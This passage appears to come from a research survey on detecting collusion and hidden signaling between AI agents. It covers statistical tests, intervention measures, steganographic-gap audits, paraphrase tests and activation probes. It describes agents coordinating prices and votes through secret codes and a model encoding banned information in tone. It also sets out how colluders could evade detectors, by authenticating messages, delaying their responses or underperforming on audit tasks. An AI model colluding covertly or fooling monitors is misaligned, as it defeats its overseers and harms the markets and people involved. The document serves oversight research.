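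Riedl tested agents that could not send each other messages. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each named a number, and the total had to match a hidden target. The agents did not know how many others there were, and after each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Riedl ran 200 groups with plain instructions, 200 in which each agent had a persona, and 200 with personas and an instruction to think about what other agents might do. He then measured how well the guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error. After correction for bias, this measure was near zero in the first two conditions and clearly positive in the third. The agents were not fully isolated, since every guess affected the feedback they all saw, but adding one line to the prompt was enough to create measurable dependence between agents that could not see each other's choices.

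A test that finds strong dependence across many groups may reveal little about a single group, and an overseer usually has only one to judge. Another of Riedl's measures compares how well the group's error predicts its own next value with how well the separate guesses do. Pooled over all groups, the evidence for dependence on this measure was very strong, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶. But only about 3.5% of individual groups had p-values below 0.05, less than the roughly 5% expected by chance.

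Mistakes in building the test can be worse than low power. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) analyzed the logs of the German wiki that OpenAI's agents had used as a message board. It tested whether pairs of edits to the same page within 24 hours came from different agents more often than chance would produce. The first test gave a p-value of about 0.0005. But the code had already removed every pair by a single agent, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs came from different agents. Shuffling the names to simulate chance gave some pairs the same name twice, so no shuffled log could match the real one, and the test would have given this result on any data. Murtuza noticed the error only because the number of pairs from different agents was identical to the total number of pairs.

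In the corrected test, 24,052 of 27,162 pairs (88.55%) came from different agents, a significantly lower share than in the shuffled logs, because agents tended to edit the same page several times in a row. The agents were openly passing each other answers, but an overseer who relied on this test would have concluded that they were mostly working alone. Of the 13,692 edits that Murtuza examined, 4,320 contained the vocabulary the agents used for passing answers, such as "relay" and "cohort". His first search, for general words like "message" and "reply", had found only 33. Murtuza warns that the corrected test, with 606 agents, had limited power to distinguish moderate coordination from chance.

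### Players who move together

When there are no messages, an overseer can apply the same measures to pairs of actions. *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games* (Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava, 2022) uses the mutual information between players' actions as an indicator of collusion. The paper reports that this indicator detected varying levels of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors and also worked in poker.

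A calculation shows why rock-paper-scissors suits the method. Suppose two of three players collude by a rule under which the first player's move determines the second's. Each can still play rock, paper and scissors a third of the time, so neither player's moves look unusual on their own, but the mutual information between their moves is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If they follow the rule in only 30% of rounds and play independently otherwise, the mutual information falls to 0.12 bits, and at 10% of rounds it falls to 0.014. When players are independent, the mutual information estimated from a log of 100 rounds exceeds about 0.07 bits one time in 20. An overseer who sets the alarm at that level will usually catch a pair that colludes in 30% of rounds and usually miss a pair that colludes in 10%.

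The calculation assumes that honest players move independently, which is plausible in rock-paper-scissors but much less so in poker, where a large raise from one player can make two honest opponents fold together. Even when honest play is independent, the measure cannot distinguish signaling from a plan made in advance. Two players who memorized the same list of moves before the game would score 1.58 bits without passing any information during it.

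### Common causes

Two agents that react to the same thing can produce the same pattern as a channel between them. The prices of the two sellers who watched demand shared about 0.32 bits of information, although neither seller looked at the other.

The remedy is to condition on the cause C, which means calculating the mutual information separately for each of its values and averaging:

I(X; Y | C) = Σ p(c) I(X; Y | C = c)

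For the two sellers this is zero, but only if the overseer has an accurate record of demand. If the record is wrong in a random 10% of rounds, conditioning on it still leaves 0.09 bits of dependence, and 100 rounds will usually be enough to make that statistically significant. Longer logs make the problem worse, because they remove the sampling bias but not this dependence. There may also be shared causes that the overseer has never thought of. For example, two copies of one language model share their training, which the logs don't record.

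A site's layout can be a common cause too. Murtuza excluded eight general-purpose pages, including the wiki's front page, from his corrected test because nearly every visitor edits such pages. Putting them back increased the number of edit pairs from 27,162 to 556,513 and the share of pairs from different agents to 95%.

Conditioning on the wrong variable can create dependence where there is no channel, or hide a channel that exists. If two bidders each enter half of all auctions, independently of each other, an overseer who studies only the auctions that exactly one of them entered will find a perfect negative correlation between their entries. If a seller's private cost affects its posted price and a rival reacts to that price, the seller's cost and the rival's reaction are dependent. Controlling for the posted price removes this dependence because the price is the signal.

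### Looking for a code in text

When agents signal through prices or moves, the overseer knows what to compare, but a written message has countless features, and any of them might carry the signal. Denamganaï's markets lasted ten hours, and sellers read each message an hour after it was sent, so one market gives nine pairs of a message and a reaction. Suppose the first letter of each message told the partner what to do, with five messages meaning "hold" and four meaning "lower", and the partner always obeyed. Five holds and four lowers can be arranged in 126 ways, and only one matches the messages exactly, so an overseer who already suspected that the first letter carried the signal would get a p-value of 1/126, or 0.008.

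An overseer without that suspicion might try 1,000 features, such as length, punctuation and particular words. If each splits the messages five to four in a way unrelated to the reactions, about eight will match the reactions perfectly by chance. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, each feature would need a p-value under 0.00005, which nine rounds cannot provide. Combining several markets helps if every pair hides its signal in the same feature, but pairs that developed their codes separately may well not do so.

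Some recent designs merge many features into one score so that the overseer makes a single decision. Ghanem's *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) proposes a detector that combines mutual information across repeated runs, identity shuffles, wording statistics, timing and tool use. It needs no access to the models. The paper's results are placeholders for experiments not yet run, so the detector's performance is unknown. Ghanem also argues that no such detector can beat chance below a certain rate of hidden information. Tailor's *Audit the Whisper* (2025) presents an earlier detector that also works from logs alone. Ghanem says that it adapts only within a fixed family of signaling schemes and was tested in environments where the agents had no tools.

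Ghanem would set the alarm threshold from control runs without collusion, at a score that only 1% or 0.1% of them exceed. The stricter threshold takes about 1,000 control runs, and they have to resemble the cases the detector will be used on. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026), which tests detectors on groups of language models that debate and then vote, includes honest groups under open cost pressure to choose the option colluders would want. A pricing detector needs the same kind of control. If all its honest runs come from stable markets, the first jump in fuel costs may trigger a false alarm.

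## Changing a signal and watching the receiver

An overseer can test whether a message affects the receiver by changing the message, keeping everything else the receiver observes and remembers the same, and checking whether it acts differently. A log can't show this directly, because it only records what the receiver did after the message it got. A common cause of the message and the action cannot produce a difference in this test, because it is the same in both versions. This holds even for causes the overseer has never thought of, whereas conditioning on logged variables only accounts for causes in the log.

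The forced price cuts in the Q-learning markets and the swapped sentences that exposed channels between language models were both interventions with large effects. To detect smaller effects, an overseer needs a way to measure them.

### The causal influence of communication

Lowe and colleagues proposed a measure that they call the causal influence of communication. The overseer needs a copy of both agents' policies and runs many test games. Each game involves five steps:

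1. Set up a new game and give each agent its observation.
2. For every message m that the sender could send, look up p(m), the probability that it would send m in this game.
3. Give the receiver each message in turn and look up p(a | m), the probability that it then takes action a.
4. Multiply the two to get p(a, m), and add over the messages to get p(a), the receiver's average behavior in this game.
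5. Calculate the mutual information between message and action, Σ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))].

The final value is the average over all games. Step 3 is the intervention because it gives the receiver messages that the sender may never have sent.

Suppose that in one game the sender is equally likely to send A or B. The receiver goes left 80% of the time after A and 40% of the time after B, which gives these probabilities:

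| | Goes left | Goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Message A | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Message B | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Overall, the receiver goes left 60% of the time. If it ignored the messages, the top left cell would be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 instead of 0.40, so that cell contributes 0.40 × log₂ (0.40 / 0.30), or 0.166 bits. The four cells add up to about 0.12 bits. If the receiver ignored the messages in a second game, the total for that game would be zero, and the average over the two games would be 0.06 bits.

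Instantaneous coordination uses the same formula but pools all the games first, which is why opposite reactions can cancel out there but not here.

The measure can still miss a perfect code. In Lewis's game, a sender that has mastered a code always sends A in state 1. Step 2 then gives A a probability of 1 and every other message a probability of 0, so the result is zero in every game, even though the receiver depends completely on the signal. This hardly matters in Lowe and colleagues' own games, where both agents saw the whole payoff table and the sender had no private state to reveal. An overseer looking for a leaked secret should instead weight the messages equally, or by how likely they are given only what the receiver knows. Either choice gives one bit in the two-state game.

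The values that Lowe and colleagues report also need care because they do not start at zero. For games with 4, 6 and 10 possible messages, they give minimum values of 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303, and explain that these occur when changing the message has no effect on the action. These are the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, so the minimum is ln M for M messages. The formula would give zero when the message has no effect. Lowe and colleagues do not explain the difference, but a calculation that weighted all messages equally and divided by p(m) once too often would produce exactly this minimum.

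The average values were 1.408, 1.797 and 2.303. If the floor is an added constant, the real influence was 0.022, 0.005 and 0.000 nats, so the highest reported value belongs to the games in which messages mattered least. Lowe and colleagues counted a game as having no influence if its value was less than 2% above the floor. That margin grows with the floor, from 0.028 nats in the smallest games to 0.046 in the largest, so larger games can show more influence and still count as having none. Their conclusion that receivers almost never listened does not depend on this criterion, because the averages are also close to the floor.

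### Influence on a single occasion

Jaques and colleagues used a closely related quantity to reward the influencers in Cleanup and Harvest. For one receiver, it is

influence = D( p(a | m, s) ‖ Σ p(a | m′, s) p(m′ | s) )

Here m is the action or message that the influencer chose, s is everything the receiver observes and remembers, and the sum runs over the alternatives m′. The first distribution describes how the receiver acts after m, and the second how it would act on average if it did not know which alternative the influencer had chosen. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them. With several receivers, the influencer's reward is the sum of D over all of them.

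In the example with A and B, the influence is 0.132 bits when the sender sends A and 0.117 bits when it sends B. The average is about 0.12 bits, as before, because Jaques and colleagues proved that the influence, averaged over the influencer's choices, equals the mutual information between those choices and the receiver's actions, given s. The weights p(m′ | s) depend on what the receiver knows and not on the sender's private state, so the formula gives the full bit for a perfect code in Lewis's game.

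A separate value for each occasion is useful because averages can hide rare signals. Suppose a sender sends B only 5% of the time, and the receiver always goes left after A and right after B. The average influence is 0.29 bits, but each B has an influence of 4.3 bits and each A only 0.07. Influence was also uneven when Jaques and colleagues gave their agents a message line. An agent's influence exceeded its own average in less than 10% of time steps, and they found strong coordination between messages and actions only when they restricted the analysis to moments of high influence. An overseer with limited time could start with those moments.

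An agent can influence another through its actions without signaling. Jaques and colleagues also built a small world in which one agent was trapped in a box that another could open. An agent with the influence reward opened it in 88% of runs, and an agent without that reward never did. The trapped agent's behavior changed largely because it could now get out, and it did not need to learn anything from the other's choice. A price cut is ambiguous in the same way, because it takes customers from a rival and may also inform the rival. Interventions on costless messages are easier to interpret, because such a message can affect a receiver only through how the receiver interprets it.

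Both measures require the receiver's action probabilities after messages it never received. Jaques and colleagues first took these probabilities from the receiver's own network. In a later experiment, each agent instead used a model that it had trained to predict the other agents' actions from their past behavior. An overseer could train a similar model on logs, but changing a message in the model's input would not be a true intervention. If an unrecorded event had affected both the messages and the receiver's actions, its effect would look like an effect of the messages.

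### Replacing a message instead of blanking it

The definition of positive listening compares a message with a blank one, but Lowe and colleagues advise against blanking messages to test a trained agent, because neural networks can behave erratically on inputs unlike any they met in training. Suppose a receiver goes left 70% of the time after either message A or message B, but only 20% of the time after a blank, which it has never seen before. Blanking its messages changes its behavior by a total variation distance of 0.5. Swapping A for B produces no change, which is the correct result because the receiver doesn't use the difference between them.

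A language model can read a blank message, but it may take the blank itself as information. For example, a seller whose partner suddenly stops writing could well become more cautious, even if the earlier messages contained no code.

The replacement must also fit the situation in which the message is sent. Denamganaï first planned to replace each message with one from another round of the same market, but dropped the plan because such a message would refer to other prices and events, and a receiver might react to the mismatch. A single replacement could also happen to mean the same as the original, which would make a receiver appear to ignore messages it was using. He instead drew four alternatives from what the sender could have said at that moment and averaged the receiver's behavior over them. Lowe and colleagues suggest similar sampling when a channel has too many possible messages to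 try them all, as is usual with text.

The simplest test is to see whether agents earn less reward without their channel. Lowe and colleagues recommend training one set of agents with the channel and another without it, since agents trained with a channel may fail when it is removed. They add that agents trained without a channel may earn just as much by settling on a convention, so equal rewards do not show that the first set's messages have no effect.

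### What only the partner can read

Changing a signal is not enough to distinguish a private code from plain speech. If a seller writes that it will lower its price, any rival that believes it may react, and changing the sentence will change the reaction. A code is different because only the intended partner can use it.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, built a measure on this difference. It involves a Receiver, which may know the code, and a Sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that does not. An auditor gives both of them a task with a known answer, once with the message and once without. The information in the message that each can use is its gain in score:

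I = (best expected score with the message) − (best expected score without it)

The steganographic gap is the Receiver's gain minus the Sentinel's:

Δ = I_Receiver − I_Sentinel

If the message raises the Receiver's accuracy from 50% to 90% and the Sentinel's from 50% to 60%, the gap between their gains is 30 percentage points. Anwar and colleagues usually divide this gap by the Receiver's gain, which gives 30 / 40 = 0.75. This means the Sentinel misses three quarters of the accuracy gain that the Receiver gets from the message.

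This is usable information, which can be much less than mutual information. An encrypted message keeps all its information for someone with the key, but a reader without the key cannot use it. Measuring the gap also requires no sample of innocent messages. Older methods of detecting hidden text compare a suspect message with normal text, but auditors do not know what a language model's normal reasoning looks like, and a good enough code can match normal text exactly.

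Anwar and colleagues tested the gap on models that wrote reasoning for their own later use, so one model was both Sender and Receiver. In the first test, the researchers enciphered a random share of the words before showing the reasoning to the Sentinel. When the Sentinel was an equally capable model, the normalized gap rose smoothly from 0 with no words enciphered to 1 with all of them enciphered.

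The second test used models trained to track a coin across a series of flips using code words for heads and tails. One model learned four code words, another learned two of those four, and a third learned none. Reading its own reasoning raised the four-word model's accuracy by 52 points. With the model that knew no code words as Sentinel, the normalized gap was 0.92, meaning that Sentinel gained only about 4 points. The gap was 0.29 with the two-word model as Sentinel, and 0.70 with the two-word model as Receiver and the model that knew no code words as Sentinel. These last two gaps differed even though the Sentinel had two unfamiliar words in both cases, so an auditor has to measure the gap and cannot predict it by counting unknown words.

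In a third test, GPT-4.1 was trained to reason in cipher while planting a secret trigger in a program. The gap grew with more training. It was smaller for Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on GPT-5, possibly because a Sentinel that shares the Receiver's base model can guess more of its cipher.

By design, the gap excludes signals that any capable reader can understand. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarize loan applications without naming the applicant's nationality, in a dataset where nationality decided the outcome. The model learned to get around the ban by writing warmly about one group and coldly about the other. Both the model and an untrained Sentinel could predict about 88% of the decisions from the summaries, so there was no positive gap.

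The gap depends heavily on the task the auditor chooses. When Anwar and colleagues enciphered words but left numbers alone, the Sentinel could still use the reasoning to solve mathematics problems but could not tell whether the reasoning mentioned being under evaluation, so the gap was near zero on the first task and large on the second. An auditor who picks a task unrelated to the hidden information will find nothing. The same can happen if the information is useful only when combined with a fact the auditor left out of the test, or if the Receiver acts on it much later.

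A gap between the Receiver's and the Sentinel's performance also doesn't show that the Sender hid anything deliberately. Anwar and colleagues give an example where the message is just a noisy hint about the answer to a yes-or-no question. A Receiver that reads it sensibly is right 69% of the time, while a Sentinel that can only repeat one answer is right 50% of the time. The 19-point gap comes entirely from their difference in ability.

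### A partner and an outsider in five markets

The steganographic gap measures what a model can extract from a message when an auditor asks it to. Denamganaï's measure, Partner-Outsider Positive Listening, instead tests how a partner uses the message in its own work. It involves rewording a message without changing its meaning, then comparing how much the partner's next action changes with how much an outsider's does. If the partner follows a code in the wording, the rewording should change its action but not the outsider's.

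He tested it in the double auction that Agrawal and colleagues had used, with three sellers, three buyers and ten trading hours. DeepSeek's v4-flash model ran every agent. In the markets with a code, two sellers had private instructions saying that their bonus depended on their combined profit. The instructions also said that a message from the first seller starting with S meant "hold your ask" and one starting with L meant "lower it", so the sellers did not develop the code themselves. Each hour, a script rather than the model chose the first seller's message from eight short remarks about the market, each of which had an S version and an L version with the same meaning.

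After the markets closed, Denamganaï took the prompts that the second seller, the partner, had received. He sampled 40 turns for each set of results, had another model paraphrase the first seller's latest message, and reran each prompt with the original message and with the paraphrase. The outsider was a fresh copy of the same model, given the partner's role and the market's public history but not the partner's private instructions, memory or notes. Withholding the notes was essential because they mentioned the code in all 40 turns sampled from the first markets with a code.

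Each reply counted as lowering, holding, raising or withdrawing the asking price. The reaction to the wording was the total variation distance between the distributions of replies to the two versions, and the measure was the partner's reaction minus the outsider's. Kullback-Leibler distance would not work because it would often be infinite with only a handful of replies.

Small samples also create differences by chance. Suppose a listener lowers or holds its price with equal probability, whatever the message. Two sets of five replies will differ by about 0.25 on average, while a listener that always holds its price will show no difference. Comparing the two listeners directly would suggest that the random one was responding to the message. Denamganaï therefore collected a second set of five replies to the unchanged message and subtracted the difference between the two sets of replies to that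 message from the difference measured when the message changed.

He ran ten markets under each of five conditions. In the fifth, the first seller used the code and also stated an intention in plain words. The intention agreed with the code in some hours and contradicted it in others. The table lists these hours separately.

| Condition | Partner's reaction minus outsider's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
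| No collusion | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.04 |
| Joint reward, neutral messages | −0.01 | −0.13 to 0.10 |
| Joint reward, intention in plain words | −0.10 | −0.22 to 0.00 |
| Joint reward and code | 0.59 | 0.41 to 0.75 |
| Code, with a plain statement that agrees | 0.48 | 0.32 to 0.64 |
| Code, with a plain statement that contradicts it | 0.53 | 0.30 to 0.74 |

Rewording the message changed the partner's behavior far more than the outsider's wherever there was a code, and the difference was close to zero where there wasn't. This separates the conditions clearly, even though ten markets per condition is a small sample.

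The message monitors did much worse. The one that read only the first seller's messages never raised an alarm. The one that read every seller's messages flagged 44 of the 50 markets but never identified the colluding pair. It flagged the markets with only the code least often, in six cases out of ten. Its alarms in the markets without collusion had some basis, because the sellers without a script talked openly about price floors.

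Denamganaï also checked that the replays were realistic. In the later markets, the partner's most common reply to the unchanged prompt matched its original action in 141 of 154 turns. A judge model rated 151 of 160 paraphrases as keeping the original meaning, and all 160 changed the first letter. But the same model had written the paraphrases, and in a trial it had recognized only 81% of pairs with the same meaning.

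The outsider raised its price in 89% of its replies to unchanged messages, so any reaction to a changed message would be hard to detect. Denamganaï therefore repeated the analysis, comparing each reply with the listener's own usual price. The values with a code were then 0.64, 0.39 and 0.54, and those without one stayed near zero.

The experiment shows that the test can detect a known code that the partner is instructed to follow, but not how the test would perform on a code that two agents had developed themselves. Dineen and colleagues provide some evidence on this from agents that had learned their codes. A receiver without its history could no longer read the messages, which put it in much the same position as an outsider. However, that comparison measured correct guesses about a secret, not ordinary business decisions.

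The test also covers only one of the two conditions for a signal. It detects whether a partner responds to wording, but not whether the wording depends on anything the sender knows. In these markets the wording did not depend on the sender's knowledge, because the script chose the letters at random. Denamganaï suggests that a positive result would incriminate both agents, but a partner that responded to accidental wording would produce the same result. An overseer would still have to show that the wording depends on the sender's private state or plans.

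### Codes that survive a paraphrase

A sender can also signal through what it chooses to say. If mentioning the weather means "hold" and mentioning freight costs means "lower", a faithful paraphrase keeps the topic and therefore the signal. Denamganaï proves that if the paraphrase preserves meaning perfectly, his measure is zero in such cases, however closely the two agents coordinate.

Anwar and colleagues measured how serious this problem is. They trained models to hide an applicant's nationality in loan summaries in six different ways. Two paraphrasers then rewrote the summaries. One was told to keep every detail, and the other to disrupt any possible hidden signal. The table gives the share of loan decisions that the trained decoder then got right. Guessing would give 50%, and the financial details alone allow about 70%.

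| Where the signal lies | Original | Light paraphrase | Heavy paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals in headings | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Style of lists | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| Choice between two synonyms | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive voice | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Risks the summary mentions | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Favorable or unfavorable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% | 100% |

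Neither paraphraser removed the last two signals, which are carried by the meaning of the text. The light paraphraser also left most of the other signals readable. The heavy one altered relevant content in 16% of the summaries that a judge model checked, and a partner might react to such a change even if there were no code. Heavier rewriting therefore leads to fewer missed codes but more false positives.

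The steganographic gap does better here because it does not depend on a paraphrase. On the original summaries, the decoder outscored a Sentinel by 27 to 52 points for all six signals. But the auditor must know what secret to test for. An overseer could run both tests, using the gap for secrets it already worries about and the paraphrase for wording-based codes when it cannot guess their content.

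### Agents that expect the test

Agents that detect a test may change their behavior to pass it. When measuring the steganographic gap, the auditor usually uses a task that differs from the agents' normal work, so a Receiver could recognize the task and deliberately do badly. Anwar and colleagues reply that the Receiver would have to do just badly enough to match the Sentinel, which is hard without information about which model is the Sentinel.

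A model whose only memory is its prompt cannot distinguish an exact replay of the logged prompt from the original occasion, so it cannot collude in the market and behave innocently only in the replay. It could recognize an edited message, though. Denamganaï concedes that colluders could authenticate their messages, which would defeat his test. He cites *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026), which also argues that outside observers generally cannot predict or reproduce the conventions that agents learn.

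Denamganaï may concede too much. Authentication would spoil a test in which the overseer plants a false signal and expects the partner to follow it. But a partner that obeys the genuine message and ignores the edited one still behaves differently in the two cases, and the paraphrase test measures that difference. To avoid detection, the partner would have to keep the code from affecting its next move. It could do so by waiting several rounds to act on the code, and a test that changes only the latest message and examines only the next action would miss the delayed response.

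### Who can run the test

Replaying a prompt requires the full prompt and the same model. The company that runs the agents will often have both, but a competition authority investigating two rival firms may have neither, and the provider may have withdrawn the model by the time the investigation starts. If an agent's weights change as it learns, the overseer would also need a copy of the model saved when the agent received the prompt.

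An overseer who controls the message line but not the models could paraphrase a random half of the messages in transit. This is still an experiment, because chance decides which messages change. But the overseer sees only one action per message instead of a set of sampled replies, so the test takes many more rounds. It also interferes with the agents' real work, and the agents may learn to send signals that survive paraphrasing.

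### The choice of outsider

The outsider may understand a message but ignore it because it comes from a competitor. This distrust is less damaging to Denamganaï's test than it first appears, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the meaning, and an outsider should not react to the change whether it trusts the sender or not. Distrust becomes a problem when the paraphrase accidentally alters the meaning. A trusting partner may then respond to the alteration while a suspicious outsider does not, and the result looks like evidence of a code.

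The markets with a joint reward and no code are a useful check on this, since the partner there had a reason to trust the first seller and still reacted no more than the outsider. In the markets with plainly stated intentions, Denamganaï also confirmed that the outsider was paying attention. Its behavior shifted by 0.05 (interval 0.003 to 0.104) depending on what the first seller said. This reaction was weak, but it was stronger, at 0.14, when he compared each reply with the outsider's own usual price.

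A partner can also make better use of a signal than an outsider for innocent reasons. The partner may be more capable, or the two agents may have worked together long enough to develop a shorthand. Anwar and colleagues recommend trying several Sentinels of different ability. A gap that persists with very capable Sentinels is stronger evidence of a code, though even they may fail to understand a harmless shorthand.

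Making the outsider more like the partner can hide the code. A copy of the same model may share a convention that comes from training, just as the isolated copies agreed on an order for the weather sentences. The outsider would then read the code as well as the partner does, and the comparison would show no difference. A model from another company avoids this, but it may also read ordinary messages differently.

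Denamganaï proposes to vary the outsider in steps. One version would also get a summary of the pair's past exchanges, and another would be a different company's model. If the difference disappears once the outsider knows the pair's history, the convention probably grew out of that history. It could still be shorthand or a secret code, because agents can learn both by working together. To tell which, the overseer has to find out what the partner learns from the wording and whether the partner was allowed to know it.

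## Reading coordination from internal activations

An overseer who has a copy of an agent's model can replay the agent's prompts and examine the activations, which are the numbers the model computes while it writes. These may differ between a colluding agent and an honest one even when their messages look alike.

### From activations to a score

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, which each layer updates in turn. In Qwen3-32B, whose weights anyone can download, the list has 5,120 numbers and passes through 64 layers. Some combinations of these numbers track features of the text or the task, although nobody assigned meanings to the individual numbers.

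An activation probe is a small classifier that looks for such a combination. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, trained probes on simulated committees. Four agents discuss two options for three rounds and then vote. In some runs, two of them have secret instructions to push the worse option and a private line on which to plan. On a hospital committee choosing who gets a liver, for instance, the two colluders know that a major donor favors the patient with the weaker claim. Training then takes four steps:

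1. Record the activations of colluding and honest agents at the last token of their public messages, in layers near the middle of the model.
2. Rescale each number to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the examples.
3. Fit a logistic regression, which gives each number a weight so that the weighted sum tends to be high for colluders and low for honest agents.
4. Scale the list of weights to length 1 and call it d.

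A new agent with rescaled activations z gets the score

s = z · d = Σ zᵢ dᵢ

If there were only two numbers and d were (0.8, 0.6), an agent at (2, 1) would score 2.2 and an agent at (−1, 0.5) would score −0.5, so the first would look more like a colluder.

Rose and colleagues kept the 36 of their 50 collusion runs in which both colluders voted as instructed and their messages showed coordination. That left 72 colluders and 72 honest agents. With 5,120 weights and 144 examples, a regression can perfectly separate almost any two groups, even random ones, so high accuracy on the training examples doesn't show that a probe detects collusion. The researchers therefore tested each probe on subject areas it had not seen. A probe trained to separate two random halves of the honest agents did no better than chance.

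### When the colluders are unknown

The overseer still has to combine the agents' scores into a verdict about the group, without knowing which agents are colluding or how many. A set of n agents could contain 2ⁿ − n − 1 different colluding groups of two or more, which is 11 for four agents and 247 for eight.

Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best in every case, and they doubt that one exists. To see why, suppose the scores are independent and normally distributed, and collusion raises each colluder's score by the same amount. If Ann and Ben are the only suspects, then by a classical theorem the best test at any given false-alarm rate adds up their two scores. If the only suspects are instead Carl and Dana, the best test adds up theirs, so no single test is best for both pairs.

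The number of colluders also affects whether an alarm works better on the highest score or the average score. In a group of eight agents, for example, honest scores might have a standard deviation of 1, and each alarm might be set to allow 1% false alarms. If two agents collude and score 3 points higher, an alarm on the highest score catches 74% of cases and an alarm on the average score catches 42%. If six collude and score 1.3 points higher, the alarm on the highest score catches 23% and the alarm on the average catches 67%.

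Rose and colleagues compared five group scores. Peak Suspicion is the highest individual score. Deception Split assumes two colluders among four agents and subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. A heated topic that raised every agent's score could trigger Peak Suspicion but would hardly change Deception Split. A third method combines the spread of the scores with their average. The other two methods use the full activations. Activation Alignment measures how similar the agents' activations are, and Sorted Concatenation orders the agents by score, joins their activations into one list and trains a classifier on it.

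### From committees to a card table

The committees are the first part of a benchmark called NARCBench. The second part, Transfer, has six other kinds of task, such as a code review in which the author and one reviewer try to get a security flaw past two honest reviewers. In the third, Stego, four agents play blackjack. One colluder tracks which cards have appeared and signals through table talk whether the remaining deck is favorable, and the other colluder adjusts its bets. The pair are instructed to signal, but they invent the codes themselves, agreeing on a new one in private before each of 20 games.

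Rose and colleagues trained the detectors on the committees and applied them to the other tasks without retraining. The table gives the AUROC of the best and worst of the five group scores.

| Model | Card game, best | Card game, worst | Other tasks, best | Other tasks, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
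| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

For each model, the best method separated the card games almost perfectly, but an overseer with no labeled cases from the new setting would not know which method to trust. The best method for GPT-OSS-20B was Activation Alignment, which was the worst method for Qwen3-32B on the other tasks.

Language models that read only the table talk did much worse than the probes, unless they were told what to look for. Qwen3-32B flagged one of the 20 crooked games. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every game, including the honest ones. When given examples from the committees, which the probes were also trained on, Claude caught 11 of the 20 with no false alarms. When given a description and examples of card counting, it caught all 20, again with no false alarms.

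The codes often worked badly. The correlation between the second colluder's bets and the state of the deck averaged 0.42, and in nine of the 20 games it was below 0.5. Rose and colleagues checked these games by hand and found that the pair were still trying to collude. Since the probes also gave high scores to games in which little information got through, they probably detect that agents are attempting the scheme, or merely have instructions to attempt it, rather than whether a signal arrives.

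Strict limits on false alarms are harder to meet, and they matter because honest groups may greatly outnumber colluding ones. On the Transfer tasks with Llama-3.1-70B, the best method caught 38% of collusion at a false-alarm rate of 1%. With only 36 honest runs, that rate allowed no false alarms, so the estimate is rough. *AgentDecept* (2026) found a similar gap in a probe for falsification by single agents, which had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 18.9% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

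### Collusion that nobody requested

Rose and colleagues also tried the committee-trained detectors on agents that had not been told to collude, in a setting designed by Shi and colleagues. Two agents judge each other's work over ten rounds. A bug limits how much they can send, so neither can check the other's work properly, but they sometimes accept it anyway. Rose and colleagues counted at least one agent as colluding in 229 of 480 rounds. Using Claude Sonnet 5 to review the agents' explanations, they found that the agents stated the coordination in only 2 of those 229 rounds.

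The detectors transferred only partly. Sorted Concatenation reached an AUROC of 0.73 and Activation Alignment reached 0.64. The three methods that depend entirely on the agents' individual scores were at chance, between 0.49 and 0.51, so the direction learned from instructed colluders did not reveal whatever the first two methods detected.

It is also unclear whether these agents were colluding. An agent that approves work it can't check may be returning a favor, or it may just be careless. If it is careless, a low score from a collusion probe is correct.

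A second test imitated the message board that OpenAI's agents had built. In 1,152 runs with four agents each, only four agents posted a solution for others to use. The AUROCs ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, but these figures mean very little because the sample was tiny and the probes came from a different model. The probes came from Qwen3-32B, while the agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B, whose activation lists are shorter, at 2,880 numbers. Rose and colleagues cut the longer lists to fit, although numbers in the same position have no particular relation across the two models. They call the test exploratory.

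### Instruction, goal and decision

In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman argue that these probes mostly detect that an agent has been instructed to collude, which is different from having a collusive goal or deciding to act on it. For example, a committee member who gets a secret note asking her to back the weaker patient may reject it, in which case she has the instruction but neither the goal nor the decision. Another member might want the same outcome without getting a note.

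Rose and colleagues cannot separate the three with their training data, because every colluder had the instruction and they kept only the runs in which both colluders acted on it. They asked every agent the same final question, which did not contain the instruction. But the instruction remained in each colluder's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads first, so it could affect all later activations. Their check with random halves of the honest agents could not reveal such an effect, since neither half had the instruction.

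The same ambiguity affects probes for lying. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a common recipe that pairs the same true statement with a prompt to be honest or a prompt to be dishonest, then trains the probe to tell which prompt the model received. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) calculates how often the label "the instruction was deceptive" agrees with "the model lied". If both prompts are equally common and the model lies at rates h under the honest prompt and k under the deceptive one, the labels agree in a share

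½[(1 − h) + k]

of cases. With h = 0 and k = 1 they always agree, so no test on those cases can tell a lie detector from an instruction detector. If the model obeys the deceptive prompt only 40% of the time, agreement falls to 70%, and the difference becomes measurable.

Mohsin and Rahman deliberately created such disagreement. They reused the 50 committee scenarios with Qwen3-14B and groups of three to eight agents. In 1,000 runs, some agents got a secret instruction to collude, and in 412 of those runs all the instructed agents voted as told. In another 300 runs, agents got the same instruction plus a sentence saying they had decided not to go along, and they refused in the private channel. For further comparison, Mohsin and Rahman also ran honest agents with private channels of their own and committees under open cost pressure.

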